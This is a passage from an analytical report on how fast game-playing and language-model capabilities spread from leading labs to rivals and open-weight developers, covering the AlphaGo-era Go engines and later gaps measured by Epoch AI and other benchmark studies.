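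The teams also started at different times. Facebook showed match level about 26 months after the Lee Sedol match and NHN about 34 months after, while Tencent took at most 12 months. But Facebook's work on ELF OpenGo took no more than about four months, so most of its lag came before the project began. A table that lists only the first member of each group to reach match level will make the group look faster than its typical member.

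### Fine Art's lag in days

Fine Art won the UEC Cup on 19 March 2017, just over twelve months (369 days) after the Lee Sedol match ended on 15 March 2016.

The Cup is an odd endpoint for the lag, because Fine Art beat only other programs there. But by 18 March, the day before, it had won thirteen games in a row against Ke Jie, by gamesorry's count. Measured by wins against a human, the lag is at most 368 days.

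The lag is shorter if Fine Art's games of November 2016 count. On 28 November, eight and a half months after the Lee Sedol match, Fine Art won five of six games against Park Junghwan. A player exactly as good as Park would win at least five of six about one time in nine, while a player exactly as good as Lee would do at least as well as AlphaGo's 4–1 about one time in five. By this measure, Fine Art's result was slightly better evidence than AlphaGo's that the program was stronger than its opponent. However, the games were informal and played on Tencent's own server, and Fine Art had split two games with Ke Jie nine days earlier. A reasonable range for the lag is eight and a half to twelve months.

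The lag is even shorter under a stricter standard, which counts an engine as superhuman only once its results against the best players make a win rate below 50% very unlikely. AlphaGo's 4–1 win doesn't meet this standard. Master met it by 4 January 2017 with its 60 wins, and Fine Art met it 73 days later, by 18 March, with its run against Ke Jie. The same standard has to apply to DeepMind and Tencent. Grace relies on the October 2017 version of AlphaGo to show that DeepMind was ahead of Ke Jie. Dating DeepMind's achievement to that month, but Fine Art's to its online games, would put Tencent seven months ahead.

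### Lags by level and group

The table gives lags in months from DeepMind's announcement. The low end of a range counts to the earliest date the evidence allows, and the high end counts to the date of the first fairly solid evidence. A free engine is one that anyone could download, whoever made it.

| Level and DeepMind's date | Large company | Small developer | Free engine | Home computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
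| Professional, 27 January 2016 | 5–7 (Fine Art) | 7–10 (Zen) | 22–25 (AQ) | 22–25 (AQ) |
| Match, 15 March 2016 | 8–12 (Fine Art) | 19–25 (Zen, Golaxy) | 24–26 (Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo) | 26–39 |
| Near-unbeaten, 4 January 2017 | 7–12 (Fine Art) | 16–24 (Golaxy) | 16–29 (ELF OpenGo, KataGo) | 29–41 |
| AlphaGo Zero after 3 days, 18 October 2017 | Unknown | Unknown | 6–16 (ELF OpenGo) | Unknown |
| AlphaGo Zero after 40 days, 18 October 2017 | Unknown | Unknown | About 32 (KataGo) | Unknown |

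Measuring the lag from when DeepMind reached the level adds three and a half months to the professional row and about six months to the AlphaGo Zero rows. The six-month figure depends on DeepMind's April 2017 manuscript already describing both versions.

Several of the high-end estimates are upper bounds, and the true lag could have been shorter, because nobody arranged a suitable test earlier. Golaxy's predecessor was playing in 2017, but Golaxy's recorded games against top professionals date from 2018. AQ came out in late 2017, and its first documented wins over professionals came in March 2018. Fine Art may have been nearly unbeaten before its January 2018 upgrade, but probably not before August 2017, when it lost to CGI and DeepZenGo. The low-end estimate for small developers at match level depends on Zen's unofficial online record of 1,300 wins and 50 losses.

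The figures that put home computers above professional level are calculated, because no top professional played a match against an engine on an ordinary PC in those years. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, the paper on the program that exploited KataGo's weaknesses, also estimated KataGo's strength in ordinary play. They started from ELF OpenGo, which beat professionals 20–0 while examining 80,000 positions a move, and assumed it would win at least 90% of its games against the world's best player. That player was rated 3,845 on Go Ratings, Rémi Coulom's rating list of professionals, so they put ELF OpenGo at 4,245 or higher. They concede that the 20 wins establish only an 83% chance of winning, and that the four professionals it beat were not all among the very best.

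Their figures imply that each doubling of the search added about 150 points to KataGo's network of June 2019. If ELF OpenGo behaved similarly, it could cut its search to about 12,000 positions, lose its 400-point lead, and still play level with the best human. A home card a quarter as fast as Facebook's V100 would need about 30 seconds a move for a search of that size, or nearly a minute with the 83% figure. So the owner of a good graphics card probably had match-level play from May 2018, when Facebook released its network, 26 months after the Lee Sedol match. The more cautious date is June 2019, when KataGo slightly passed Facebook's improved network. KataGo won all three matches Wu ran between the two, which covered small searches, large searches and equal thinking time.

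Programs running on home computers took longer to become nearly unbeatable by humans. On the same scale, KataGo's June 2020 network would rate about 4,500 when examining 5,000 positions a move, enough to win about 98% of games against the best human. In August 2020, a large KataGo network examined about 100,000 positions a minute on two RTX 2080 Ti cards, so one card could examine 5,000 in about six seconds.

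### Why AlphaGo Zero's level is hard to date

No outside engine of comparable strength ever played AlphaGo Zero. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* reports that DeepMind's final tournament included the outside programs Crazy Stone, Pachi and GNU Go, but AlphaGo Zero was rated 5,185 and Crazy Stone about 1,900. With that gap, Crazy Stone would win about one game in 160 million, so the tournament results can't be used to compare AlphaGo Zero with later engines.

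Programs that have never played each other are usually compared through a chain of Elo ratings, which adds up the gaps between players that have met. Wang and colleagues tried this on a private copy of AlphaZero, retrained with the original code, but they could not test the copy themselves. It examined only 800 positions a move, and they linked it to human ratings through several opponents.

| Link to human players | AlphaZero's estimated strength at 800 positions a move |
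|---|---|
| GNU Go, from its rank on the KGS server | 3,174, about 300th in the world |
| Pachi with a search of 100,000 | 3,419, about 100th in the world |
| Pachi with a search of 10,000 | 3,813, just below the best human |
| AlphaGo Lee, through its match with Lee Sedol | Slightly stronger than Lee Sedol |

The same program with the same search thus gets ratings that span about 640 points, a gap at which the stronger player would win 98 games in 100. One cause is the large rating gaps between the programs used to link the scales. AlphaZero was rated 1,868 points above the weaker Pachi, which means it should lose about one game in 47,000. A gap that large depends almost entirely on the Elo formula being right for very lopsided contests.

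The link through Lee Sedol is uncertain because it rests on only five games. AlphaGo Lee's 4–1 win converts to a lead of 240 Elo points, but the result is compatible with any chance of winning each game between about 28% and 99%. AlphaGo Lee could therefore have been anything from 160 points weaker than Lee to 900 points stronger. Any comparison with human players that relies on this match has the same uncertainty.

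We also can't infer much about AlphaZero's full strength from results at 800 positions a move, because it examined nearly a million a move when it beat AlphaGo Zero. Searching 20 times as many positions added 1,040 points to AlphaZero's rating, whereas Wang and colleagues estimate that searching 50 times as many added only about 830 to the rating of KataGo's 2019 network. An extrapolation from 800 positions to a million could therefore be off by many hundreds of points.

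### What later engines make of AlphaGo's games

Go players have also used newer engines to review AlphaGo's games. In *Bot strength*, a thread that wineandgolover started on Life in 19x19, Uberdude argued that Leela Zero and KataGo, searching only tens of thousands of positions per move, were stronger than AlphaGo had been against Lee Sedol. He reasoned that where the engines chose different moves from AlphaGo's, their continuations looked convincing. Leela Zero and DeepMind's own teaching tool both showed that a forcing move AlphaGo played in the second game would have turned out badly if Lee had resisted.

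Uberdude also noticed that in one common corner position, AlphaGo Lee connected its stones with a loose, "hanging" shape. Leela Zero used to prefer this shape but later switched to a solid connection, which AlphaGo Zero also preferred. He took this as a sign that AlphaGo Lee was at an earlier stage of the same development.

An engine reviewing another engine's games judges the moves by its own evaluations, so it tends to count differences as mistakes. The teaching tool is a useful check because it came from a stronger version of AlphaGo. This makes the case against AlphaGo Lee fairly good, though Uberdude said he had no solid proof. The method helps little with AlphaGo Zero, because there is no stronger DeepMind program to check when a later engine disagrees with it.

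Another member thought that KataGo had very likely passed the 40-day AlphaGo Zero on equal hardware. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, KataGo gets information about ladders and about the empty points next to each chain of stones, and it learns to estimate the score, which are good reasons to expect better play for the same computation. Most users don't have equal hardware, though. A member called gennan worked out that AlphaGo Master had examined about a million positions a minute for the teaching tool, ten times as many as two RTX 2080 Ti cards would. By the two rates of improvement above, a tenfold difference in search is worth roughly 500 to 800 points, although the networks were not the same size.

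Opinions about the private engines had even less evidence behind them. In Kirby's thread *How strong is Leela Zero compared to AlphaGo?*, the member moha guessed that Fine Art was about as strong as Master and perhaps AlphaGo Zero, with Leela Zero a stone or so weaker. He added that such speculation means little unless the hardware is specified.

### A shorter chain to AlphaGo Zero

KataGo's author, David Wu, described ELF OpenGo on Jane Street's blog as a "multi-thousand-GPU replication of one of AlphaZero's runs". This suggests a way to compare open programs with DeepMind's without using human players as a reference.

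Facebook's second run produced about 20 million games, close to the 21 million of AlphaZero's Go run, and its network was the same size as that of the 3-day AlphaGo Zero. This estimate therefore assumes that the Facebook network and the 3-day AlphaGo Zero were about equally strong. KataGo's June 2019 network was slightly stronger than Facebook's, and its June 2020 network was stronger again by more than 700 points according to KataGo's summary, or by about 1,000 according to its table of test games. DeepMind's charts put the 3-day AlphaGo Zero at about 4,500 and the 40-day version at 5,185, a difference of about 685. On that assumption, KataGo would have caught up with the 40-day version by June 2020, 32 months after DeepMind announced it.

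The least certain step is the assumption about Facebook's network, which never played a DeepMind program. If it was 300 points weaker than the 3-day AlphaGo Zero, the conclusion holds only on the larger of KataGo's two figures, and then barely. DeepMind also measured its two versions at different thinking times, 0.4 seconds a move on one chart and 5 seconds on the other. Wu warns that even among KataGo's own networks, one rated 400 points above another might not win exactly the ten games per loss that the formula predicts. He wrote in the same summary that the first KataGo run, from February 2019, was "just barely superhuman" at best, which rules out an earlier date for KataGo.

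ELF OpenGo is the obvious candidate for the first free engine to reach the level of the 3-day version of AlphaGo Zero. Facebook released its first network in May 2018, six months after DeepMind's announcement, and it was only about 150 Elo points weaker than the February 2019 network. Either network could have been the first at that level.

### Handicap stones as a second ruler

Handicap results measure a gap in strength without Elo. In DeepMind's figures, AlphaGo Lee was three stones stronger than AlphaGo Fan, a gap of 595 Elo points, and Master was three stones stronger than AlphaGo Lee, a gap of 1,119. A stone was therefore worth about 200 points between the weaker pair and 370 between the stronger, presumably because strong players waste less of an advantage.

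In January 2018, Fine Art won 30 of 34 games against professionals while giving them two stones. That 88% win rate corresponds to another 350 Elo points, or one to two more stones, which places Fine Art three to four stones above its opponents. Master should be in the same range, since it was three stones stronger than a program that had beaten Lee Sedol. This suggests that Fine Art had roughly caught up with Master by January 2018, twelve months after Master's online games. The comparison is generous to Fine Art, because the average professional on Fox was weaker than Lee, and Li Qincheng beat Fine Art under tournament conditions in November 2018.

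Shin Jin-seo's match against KataGo in July 2026 is a better-documented test. Korean newspapers agree that Shin won 2–1 with two handicap stones in every game. He resigned the first game after 245 moves. International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1* reports that his estimated chance of winning had been above 99% until an error in the lower right corner. He won the second game by 4.5 points and the third by 11.5.

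The conditions favored Shin. He had five hours a game and then 30 seconds a move, while KataGo had to play each move within 20 seconds, on four RTX 3090 cards connected by the online Go service Tygem (Segye Ilbo, *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다*). KataGo also had to stop calculating while Shin was thinking (Yangcheng Evening News, *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！*, 2026). It could reportedly calculate 26,000 variations in 20 seconds (Korea JoongAng Daily, *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match*). If these are positions, that is a third of what ELF OpenGo examined in 2018.

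In *go lives*, Lantz calls two stones a slight advantage, roughly one extra move at the start. Black moves first in any game, an advantage worth about six points by Golaxy's estimate, and a whole extra move is worth about twice that. Together they come to 18 points, close to Shin's 18.5-point lead before the first move. This works only if White received almost no komi. The winning margins ended in half points, so the komi was probably half a point. The two stones were therefore a full handicap, unlike the one Li may have received in 2018.

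Shin had put his chance of beating KataGo at about 10%, according to Chosun Online's *AIに勝った「人間の囲碁」…囲碁世界1位の申真諝九段、1敗の後に2連勝で逆転* (2026). He was probably too pessimistic, since a player with a 10% chance in each game would win at least two of three only about one time in 36. A player with a 13.5% chance would do so one time in 20. If 13.5% is the lowest plausible figure, KataGo's lead over Shin under these conditions was at most two stones plus about 320 Elo points, or three to three and a half stones in all. The Korea Times reported that, before the match, some analysts had suggested he might need as many as six stones. That was less far-fetched than it now sounds, because KataGo had often beaten professionals who took three or four stones (Kyunghyang Shinmun's *‘바둑’ 신진서, 현존 최강 ‘카타고’에 첫 공식 승리···이세돌 10년 만에 AI 넘었다*).

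The Elo chains imply a wider gap. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) estimates that the KataGo network Wang and colleagues attacked would rate about 5,120 when examining 4,096 positions a move, nearly 1,250 points above the highest rating any person had reached by May 2024. At 370 points a stone, Shin's result implies a gap of at most about 1,060, and he faced a newer KataGo with a larger search. The chain may overstate KataGo's lead, because it starts from the assumption that ELF OpenGo would beat the best human 90% of the time and then adds up gaps between engines. A stone may also be worth more than 370 points at this level. Shin's long thinking time must also have helped, and he could use it to protect a lead. He said after the match that in an even game he would have to go back to his own fighting style and create complications (Kyunghyang Shinmun's *2분25초나 걸린 ‘신’의 첫수, 최강 카타고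 허를 찔렀다···인간의 ‘자유의지’ AI의 완벽함 깨*).

Chosun Online also reports an estimate, without naming its source, that the AlphaGo of 2016 would need a three-stone handicap to play evenly with today's KataGo. DeepMind gave the same figure for the gap between AlphaGo Lee and Master. Taken literally, the two estimates imply that the KataGo of 2026 is no stronger than the Master of January 2017. That is very unlikely, because AlphaGo Zero won 89 of 100 games against Master and KataGo has trained for years since it passed ELF OpenGo. Handicap stones probably become a poor measure of the difference between engines once both play close to perfectly. They can help date when Fine Art reached Master's level, but not when any program reached AlphaGo Zero's.

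## How much did DeepMind's publications cause the spread?

Tencent followed AlphaGo's win over Lee Sedol within about a year, and its engineers had based Fine Art on DeepMind's first paper. DeepMind's publications are the obvious reason for the short lag, but they may not be the only one. The paper came out with the news that a program had beaten a professional, and that news alone may have persuaded companies to invest. Some of the paper's ideas were already public, so other groups might have reached the same strength without it, though somewhat later.

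### What DeepMind released

| Date | Release | What a developer could use | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 January 2016 | *Nature* paper on AlphaGo Fan | Design and training of the policy and value networks | Changes made for the Lee Sedol match |
| 29 December 2016 to 4 January 2017 | Master's 60 online games | Moves to study | The method |
| From 27 May 2017 | 50 games AlphaGo played against itself | Moves to study | The method |
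| 18 October 2017 | *Nature* paper on AlphaGo Zero, with games | The network, the training loop and most settings | Number of machines generating games, a search constant |
| 5 December 2017 | AlphaZero preprint | A simpler training loop, and the number of machines | Several settings |
| After the preprint | Teaching tool, announced in May 2017 | AlphaGo's judgement of openings | The method |
| December 2018 | *Science* paper on AlphaZero | Pseudocode with nearly all the settings | Code that runs |

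DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis (2016), announced the first result in *AlphaGo*. The accompanying paper gave developers a design that a company had enough computing power to copy. According to the *AlphaGo tutorial slides*, training the policy network on human games took four weeks on 50 GPUs, or 1,400 GPU-days. That is a twentieth of what Facebook used for its first ELF OpenGo run, though the value network required additional computing.

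Go players quickly saw the possibilities. In *Paper discussion* on the Life in 19x19 forum, emeraldemon worked out that a version with only the move-predicting network and fast rollouts should still be slightly stronger than Zen or Crazy Stone. The member was tempted to build a small one with Google's new free software for neural networks, and wondered whether a program could learn from random play, without human games. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero did so 21 months later.

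The January 2016 paper did not cover the version that beat Lee Sedol. Silver and colleagues described that version, AlphaGo Lee, only in October 2017. It had larger networks and a better-trained value network, which learned from fast games by the whole program instead of games by the policy network alone. DeepMind repeated this step several times. Tencent's Liu Yongsheng had already claimed in March 2017 to have a better value network than the published one, so a capable team could apparently improve on the design without further help.

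The game records were far more useful to players than to developers. Master's 60 games and the 50 self-play games contain about 22,000 positions, assuming 200 moves a game, which is less than a thousandth of the 30 million on which DeepMind trained its first policy network. Developers could use the teaching tool to compare an engine's openings with AlphaGo's, but not to learn how to train an engine.

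DeepMind also wanted others to use its methods. Hassabis and Silver (2017) announced AlphaGo's retirement from competition in *AlphaGo's next move*. They promised one more paper that year and hoped other developers would "pick up the baton" and build strong programs.

That paper, on AlphaGo Zero, described the network and most of the training settings. It also showed which changes mattered most. A residual network, whose shortcuts between layers make deep networks easier to train, added more than 600 Elo points. Combining the policy and value networks added about 600 more. DeepMind measured both gains with networks trained on AlphaGo Zero's games, so a team training on weaker games might have gained less.

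### What replicators had to work out

Two days after the paper came out, Pascutto (2017) reported in *Zero performance*, a post to the Computer-go mailing list, that he had rebuilt the full network. His GTX 1080 Ti, a high-end home graphics card, needed 9.3 seconds for a self-play move that took DeepMind 0.4 seconds. At 200 moves a game, one such card would need about 1,700 years to play the 29 million games of the 40-day run.

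Pascutto had first estimated seven years, because the paper mentioned 64 GPUs. Those GPUs only trained the network, and DeepMind had not said how many machines generated the games. Another member passed on a claim that DeepMind had used thousands of TPUs, which Pascutto thought made much more sense.

People on the list then helped Pascutto reduce the computation needed. Álvaro Begué suggested halving the number of blocks and channels, which would cut it by a factor of eight. Pascutto added that 400 simulations a move might be enough instead of 1,600. Together these changes would cut the computation by a factor of 32, from 1,700 years to about 53, but would weaken the program by an unknown amount. He expected about ten volunteers, or 80 with luck, but several hundred joined.

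Facebook's team had plenty of hardware and still found gaps. In his slides, Tian, in *Reproducing AlphaZero with ELF*, summed up DeepMind's releases as "Impressive Results, No code, No model". One gap was in the formula for the search bonus, which the October paper gives as

$$U(s,a) = c_{\text{puct}}\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

The square root is of the total number of visits to the position so far, and the constant *c*<sub>puct</sub> sets how much the search explores. If the constant is too low, the search misses good moves, and if it is too high, the search covers too many moves to go deep. DeepMind did not give the constant's value. Tian and colleagues chose 1.5, which did better than 0.5 or 5 in short training runs.

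They also had to choose a "virtual loss", a temporary penalty that stops parallel parts of the search from all exploring the same line. With a penalty of 0.1, their engine won only 22% of its games against the same engine with a penalty of 1, a deficit of about 220 Elo points. A penalty of 0.5 performed about the same as 1, so developers could find a workable value by trial.

The AlphaZero preprint made replication easier by dropping AlphaGo Zero's test for new networks. Facebook trained two small networks for 12 hours, one with each method, and the one trained with AlphaZero's method won all 100 games between them. Even so, *Minigo* (2019), a workshop paper on the project of the same name, reports that matching Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo took ten days on 800 of Google's TPUs.

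### The pseudocode of December 2018

Leela Chess Zero's developers had been working from DeepMind's earlier papers for about a year when the *Science* paper came out. Their *AlphaZero paper, and Lc0 v0.19.1* (2018) lists eight differences they found between AlphaZero and their program.

AlphaZero's search constant, for example, turned out to grow during the search. AlphaZero also scored untried moves as losses, while Leela Chess Zero had scored them about the same as the current position. Pascutto had noticed in 2017 that the first AlphaGo paper also left out how untried moves were scored.

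The most harmful difference was in how the programs chose moves during training. Following the preprint, Leela Chess Zero chose moves partly at random throughout each game to vary the games. The *Science* paper's text still described this method, but its pseudocode limited the randomness to each side's first 15 moves. Leela's developers thought that random blunders late in the game had taught their network to wait for an opponent's mistake. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela in December* (2019) calls these settings the main cause of the engine's poor endgames.

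Even the pseudocode left questions, some of which Matthew Lai of DeepMind answered in *Alphazero news* (2018), a thread on the chess programming forum TalkChess. He explained that the search used values from 0 to 1, whereas the paper scored results from −1 to 1. The search constants depend on this scale, so a developer who copied them but used the wrong scale would get a different search.

Opinions of the *Science* paper depended on what readers wanted from it. The pseudonymous writer gwern found no important differences from the preprint, which is fair as a judgment of how the method works. But for people trying to run it, the differences saved weeks of experiments. ChessBase's *Leela Chess Zero* is too generous in saying that DeepMind's papers "detailed exactly how it was achieved".

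Still, the missing details slowed developers but didn't stop them. Tanksley and Wunsch report that Leela Chess Zero beat its first grandmaster in April 2018, eight months before DeepMind published its pseudocode. Fine Art, Golaxy and ELF OpenGo were superhuman by December 2018, when the *Science* paper appeared, so it can't have caused their success.

### What DeepMind kept, and why

DeepMind never released the original programs' code, weights or full set of training games. In May 2017 Hassabis told The Verge that there were "complications" in releasing AlphaGo, but that he was happy for others to use the research. In the TalkChess thread, Lai stressed that he was giving his personal opinion. He said AlphaZero depended so closely on DeepMind's and Google's systems that releasing it would take a lot of work, and he saw little scientific value in doing so because the ideas and algorithms were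 what mattered.

Tanksley and Wunsch suggest a commercial motive, which is plausible but their own inference. They are wrong that DeepMind withheld the network's architecture, at least for Go, since Pascutto rebuilt it from the paper in two days. DeepMind did later publish an AlphaZero program in OpenSpiel, its free software for research on games, but Birchfield noted in *Deepmind releases AlphaZero code* that it was a reimplementation.

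The effect of withholding the weights is easier to estimate than the effect of publishing the method. Leela Zero's code, which could run a network like AlphaGo Zero's, came out a week after the paper. If DeepMind had also released the weights, owners of good graphics cards could have had a superhuman engine in late October 2017. Instead, they had to wait about six months, until Facebook's release on 2 May 2018.

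### Ideas that were public before AlphaGo

Programmers had shown before AlphaGo that neural networks could predict strong players' moves. Tian and colleagues cite preprints from 2014 and 2015 by Clark and Storkey, Maddison and co-authors, and Tian and Zhu. The Maddison paper was not independent of DeepMind, because two of its four authors, Aja Huang and David Silver, later helped build AlphaGo.

These ideas were enough for strong amateur play, as Facebook's Darkforest had shown before DeepMind's paper. Fine Art passed amateur 6 dan in June 2016, so most of its progress up to then did not require the paper's new ideas.

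Programs won with four handicap stones against 9 dan professionals in 2014 and with three in 2016. At one stone every two years, they would have won even games at that level around 2022. This is a rough guess from a handful of exhibition games, and move-predicting networks might have sped up progress. Still, it suggests that public ideas alone would not have produced an engine like Fine Art by March 2017.

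The value network was the main thing the other programs lacked. Earlier Go programs, such as NeuroGo, had learned to judge positions by self-play, but Silver and colleagues note that they reached only weak amateur level. In the January 2016 paper, DeepMind showed that a value network could work and explained how to stop it from memorising game results. Zen and Leela both added one within about a year.

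AlphaGo Zero also combined ideas from elsewhere. Cazenave attributes its progress to residual networks, the combined policy and value network, and Expert Iteration, in which a network learns from the tree search that it guides. He credits residual networks and Expert Iteration to separate papers. A commercial developer on Pascutto's thread had already tried residual networks for choosing moves in 2016. But it was harder to know that these ideas would work together than to have each of them, and nobody outside DeepMind is known to have trained a strong Go engine from random play before October 2017.

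### Nine months with the result but not the method

DeepMind showed Master's strength in January 2017 and published the method in October. The nine and a half months in between are the best available test of whether seeing a result is enough for other developers to match it. Master used the same network design, training algorithm and search as AlphaGo Zero, but its training started from human games and it kept the older programs' hand-made features and rollouts.

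No other team is known to have matched Master before the October paper, which is some evidence that the result alone was not enough for them to do so. Fine Art still lost to CGI and DeepZenGo in August. By the following January, Fine Art was regularly beating professionals who had two handicap stones, and by spring Golaxy and ELF OpenGo also rarely lost to professionals.

This pattern suggests that the October paper helped teams go from beating champions to hardly ever losing to them, but the evidence is moderate at best. Tencent has not said whether its January upgrade used AlphaGo Zero's method, and three more months of training and better hardware could also explain the gain. Tian and colleagues list Fine Art, Golaxy and "DeepZen" among private reimplementations of DeepMind's programs without giving evidence, and both Fine Art and Zen were beating professionals before the October paper.

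Teams also had a good reason to wait, because they knew from 27 May that DeepMind planned to publish its improvements later that year. A small team could sensibly have saved its money until then, which would make the paper look more necessary than it was. On the other hand, the teams were not working from Master's result alone, since they already had the 2016 paper and knew from the May post that AlphaGo had become "its own teacher".

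Leela Zero's development doesn't distinguish between the two explanations either, because the October paper both gave developers instructions for training from random play and provided the first proof that this worked in Go at superhuman level. The speed of Pascutto's response shows that the instructions were good, but not how long he would have needed if DeepMind had announced only the 100–0 score against AlphaGo Lee.

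### Did replication go nowhere after the first paper?

Tanksley and Wunsch give the October paper even more credit, since they say that attempts to replicate AlphaGo had gone nowhere before it.

In May 2017, Hassabis said that Fine Art and DeepZenGo had reached about 9 dan using deep-learning techniques similar to AlphaGo's, according to the American Go E-Journal. By then, both programs had beaten champions, using value networks built after DeepMind's January 2016 paper.

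The claim is much closer to the truth for free programs, which have no documented wins over professionals before early 2018. Tanksley and Wunsch mostly discuss open projects, and outside researchers could not use Fine Art to check DeepMind's results.

Their explanation, that developers could not get enough games by strong players, is weak even for those projects. Leela's policy network had trained on slightly more human positions than AlphaGo's. Finding good games for the value network was harder. DeepMind had generated 30 million by having the policy network play itself without search, which takes about 4.5 billion runs of the network at 150 moves a game. AlphaGo Zero's method removed the need for human games, but generating its own over three days took more than a trillion network runs, over 200 times as many.

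AlphaGo Zero was probably easier for hobbyists to copy because its simpler design let one programmer write the software in a week, and volunteers could then supply the computing power.

### No case with a secret method

Every engine besides AlphaGo that reached professional strength did so after DeepMind published its January 2016 paper. No team tried to match AlphaGo knowing only that it had won, so without publication the spread could have taken anywhere from a few months to several years longer. The developers' accounts don't settle this. Liu, for example, could say that his team had followed the paper, but not how long the work would have taken without it.

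IBM's Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, is not a good comparison. IBM kept the machine to itself, but Deep Blue relied on alpha-beta search, which chess programmers had used for decades, and its developers described it in a 2002 paper.

DeepMind had always used a method for some months before rivals learned it, which also makes the effect of its publications harder to judge. If DeepMind had waited longer to publish, the rivals' lag might have grown by the same amount, or by less if they had found the improvements themselves, as Tencent may have done with its value network.

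## How fast have language-model capabilities spread?

OpenAI published the method behind its language model GPT-3 in May 2020 but did not release the weights, as DeepMind had done with AlphaGo Zero. Ben Cottier's *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a Rethink Priorities study of nine models with evidence up to November 2022, traces how other developers caught up. Since then, several groups have measured how far open-weight models trail closed models, which people can use only through the developer's own service. Most of their estimates fall between three and ten months.

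### How developers caught up with GPT-3

A language model is trained to predict text. Cottier called one GPT-3-like if, among other criteria, its training used at least 10^23 arithmetic operations, about a third as many as GPT-3's. Seven of the nine models he studied qualified.

DeepMind was the quickest to surpass GPT-3. It had a better model, Gopher, in December 2020, seven months after the GPT-3 paper. Meta set out to copy GPT-3 and released OPT-175B in May 2022, 23 months after the paper. EleutherAI, an independent research collective, had also tried to copy GPT-3 but failed.

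The 23-month figure is uncertain because it treats Meta's OPT as a successful copy of GPT-3. Cottier counted a copy as successful if it had the same design and scored within 2% of the original on the same benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions or tasks. Meta's paper, *OPT*, calls the model "comparable to GPT-3", but Cottier later wrote in a forum comment that he would probably no longer class it as a successful replication. Researchers also needed Meta's approval to download it. In mid-November 2022, nearly 30 months after the GPT-3 paper, Cottier was 90% confident that nobody could immediately download a model that was uncontroversially better than GPT-3.

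The main obstacle to building a GPT-3-like model was the cost of computing. Cottier estimated that OpenAI spent $49 million on computing for GPT-3, including trial runs (90% interval $15–130 million), and that Meta spent $6 million for OPT-175B ($4–10 million). Better chips explain part of the saving. Expertise was the next biggest obstacle, while data was cheap and most of the necessary ideas were public. He was 85% confident that every publicly known GPT-3-like model of the first two years came from a company that worked on machine learning and had more than $10 million in capital, or from a partnership with one.

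DeepMind and Google already had the money and skills to build a model like GPT-3. In Cottier's view, they had not realized how useful such models would be or how predictably they would improve with size. Across his cases, publicity about GPT-3 sped up other developers more than sponsored computing or free training software did.

He also estimated how long rivals would have needed if the leader had not published, which the Go record doesn't show. He thought that without OpenAI's papers, another developer would have either developed a model as capable as GPT-3 or discovered the scaling laws behind it after about six months, with a 90% interval of one to 18 months. This is a judgment rather than a measurement, and the interval is too wide to tell whether publication mattered a little or a lot.

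### Epoch AI's index

Developers now release language models too often for case studies, so researchers compare test scores instead. The research institute Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150 on this index.

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023 (90% interval 1.1 to 5.3), or seven index points (interval 0 to 14). The gap varied a lot. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to catch up with GPT-4, but Meta's Llama 3.1-405B matched the best closed model from July to September 2024.

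Epoch AI repeated the study for 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, it found the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. The average gap was four months, or eight points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11 points. Four months is well within the error of the first study, so this is little evidence that the gap had grown.

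The result depends heavily on how Epoch treats near ties. Epoch counts an open-weight model as having caught up if it beats the older closed model in at least 5% of resampled versions of the data. If the open model's best estimate had to be strictly higher, the average gap would be six months. For example, Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. That is between the scores of GPT-5, then eight months old, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, then five months old. But Kimi K2.6's margin of error runs from 148 to 159, which includes the estimate for GPT-5.5, a closed model released three days later.

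A gap in points, unlike a gap in months, raises the question of how long open-weight models will need to reach today's closed frontier. The closed frontier took eight and a half months to rise by about eight points, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. At that pace, an open-weight model eight points behind would need as long to catch up. At least one open-weight model probably caught up faster. By July 2026, after a lag of three months, Moonshot's Kimi K3 was about level with GPT-5.5 on another index, from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, a Japanese report on an analysis by the research firm RedMonk.

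### What runs on one graphics card

Most people cannot run the largest open-weight models at home, so in August 2025 Epoch AI looked at those that fit on the best consumer graphics card. That card was then Nvidia's RTX 5090, which cost under $2,500. Epoch AI concluded that these models matched the best closed models of 6 to 12 months earlier.

The card's memory can hold a model with up to 40 billion weights, stored at about half a byte each, along with the working memory for a text of about 8,000 tokens (words or parts of words). Epoch drew trend lines through the scores of the best small models and the best models of any size, then calculated the average time lag between them. The small models lagged by 6.3 months on Artificial Analysis's index, just over seven months on two benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, and 12.4 months on LM Arena, which ranks models by users' preferences.

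One of the small models was EXAONE 4.0 32B, which the Korean company LG released in July 2025. It scored 74% on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. OpenAI's o1 had scored 75% seven months earlier.

Epoch warns that developers are more likely to tune small models to particular benchmarks, so the lag in everyday use may be longer. Models that reason at length can also average 20,000 tokens per answer, and on Epoch's figures the extra working memory would leave room for only about 25 billion weights.

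### Public and private tests

*How far behind are open models?* (2026), by the group that made WeirdML, a private benchmark of machine-learning tasks, compares open and closed models on 17 benchmarks. Open models were four to six months behind on the nine public benchmarks, whose questions anyone can see, and eight to ten months behind on the eight private ones.

The group set a series of thresholds on each benchmark, usually five percentage points apart, and measured the time between the first closed model passing each threshold and the first open model doing so. OpenAI's o1-preview passed several thresholds on 12 September 2024 and DeepSeek R1 passed the same ones on 20 January 2025, so each of those counts as a gap of 4.3 months. There are about 110 such measurements.

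This method tends to give longer lags than Epoch's. Suppose closed models reach 20% in January and 40% in June, and no open model reaches either score until one gets 40% in October. The threshold method records lags of nine months and four months, although the open model is only four months behind. The group counts both because open models did take nine months longer to reach 20%.

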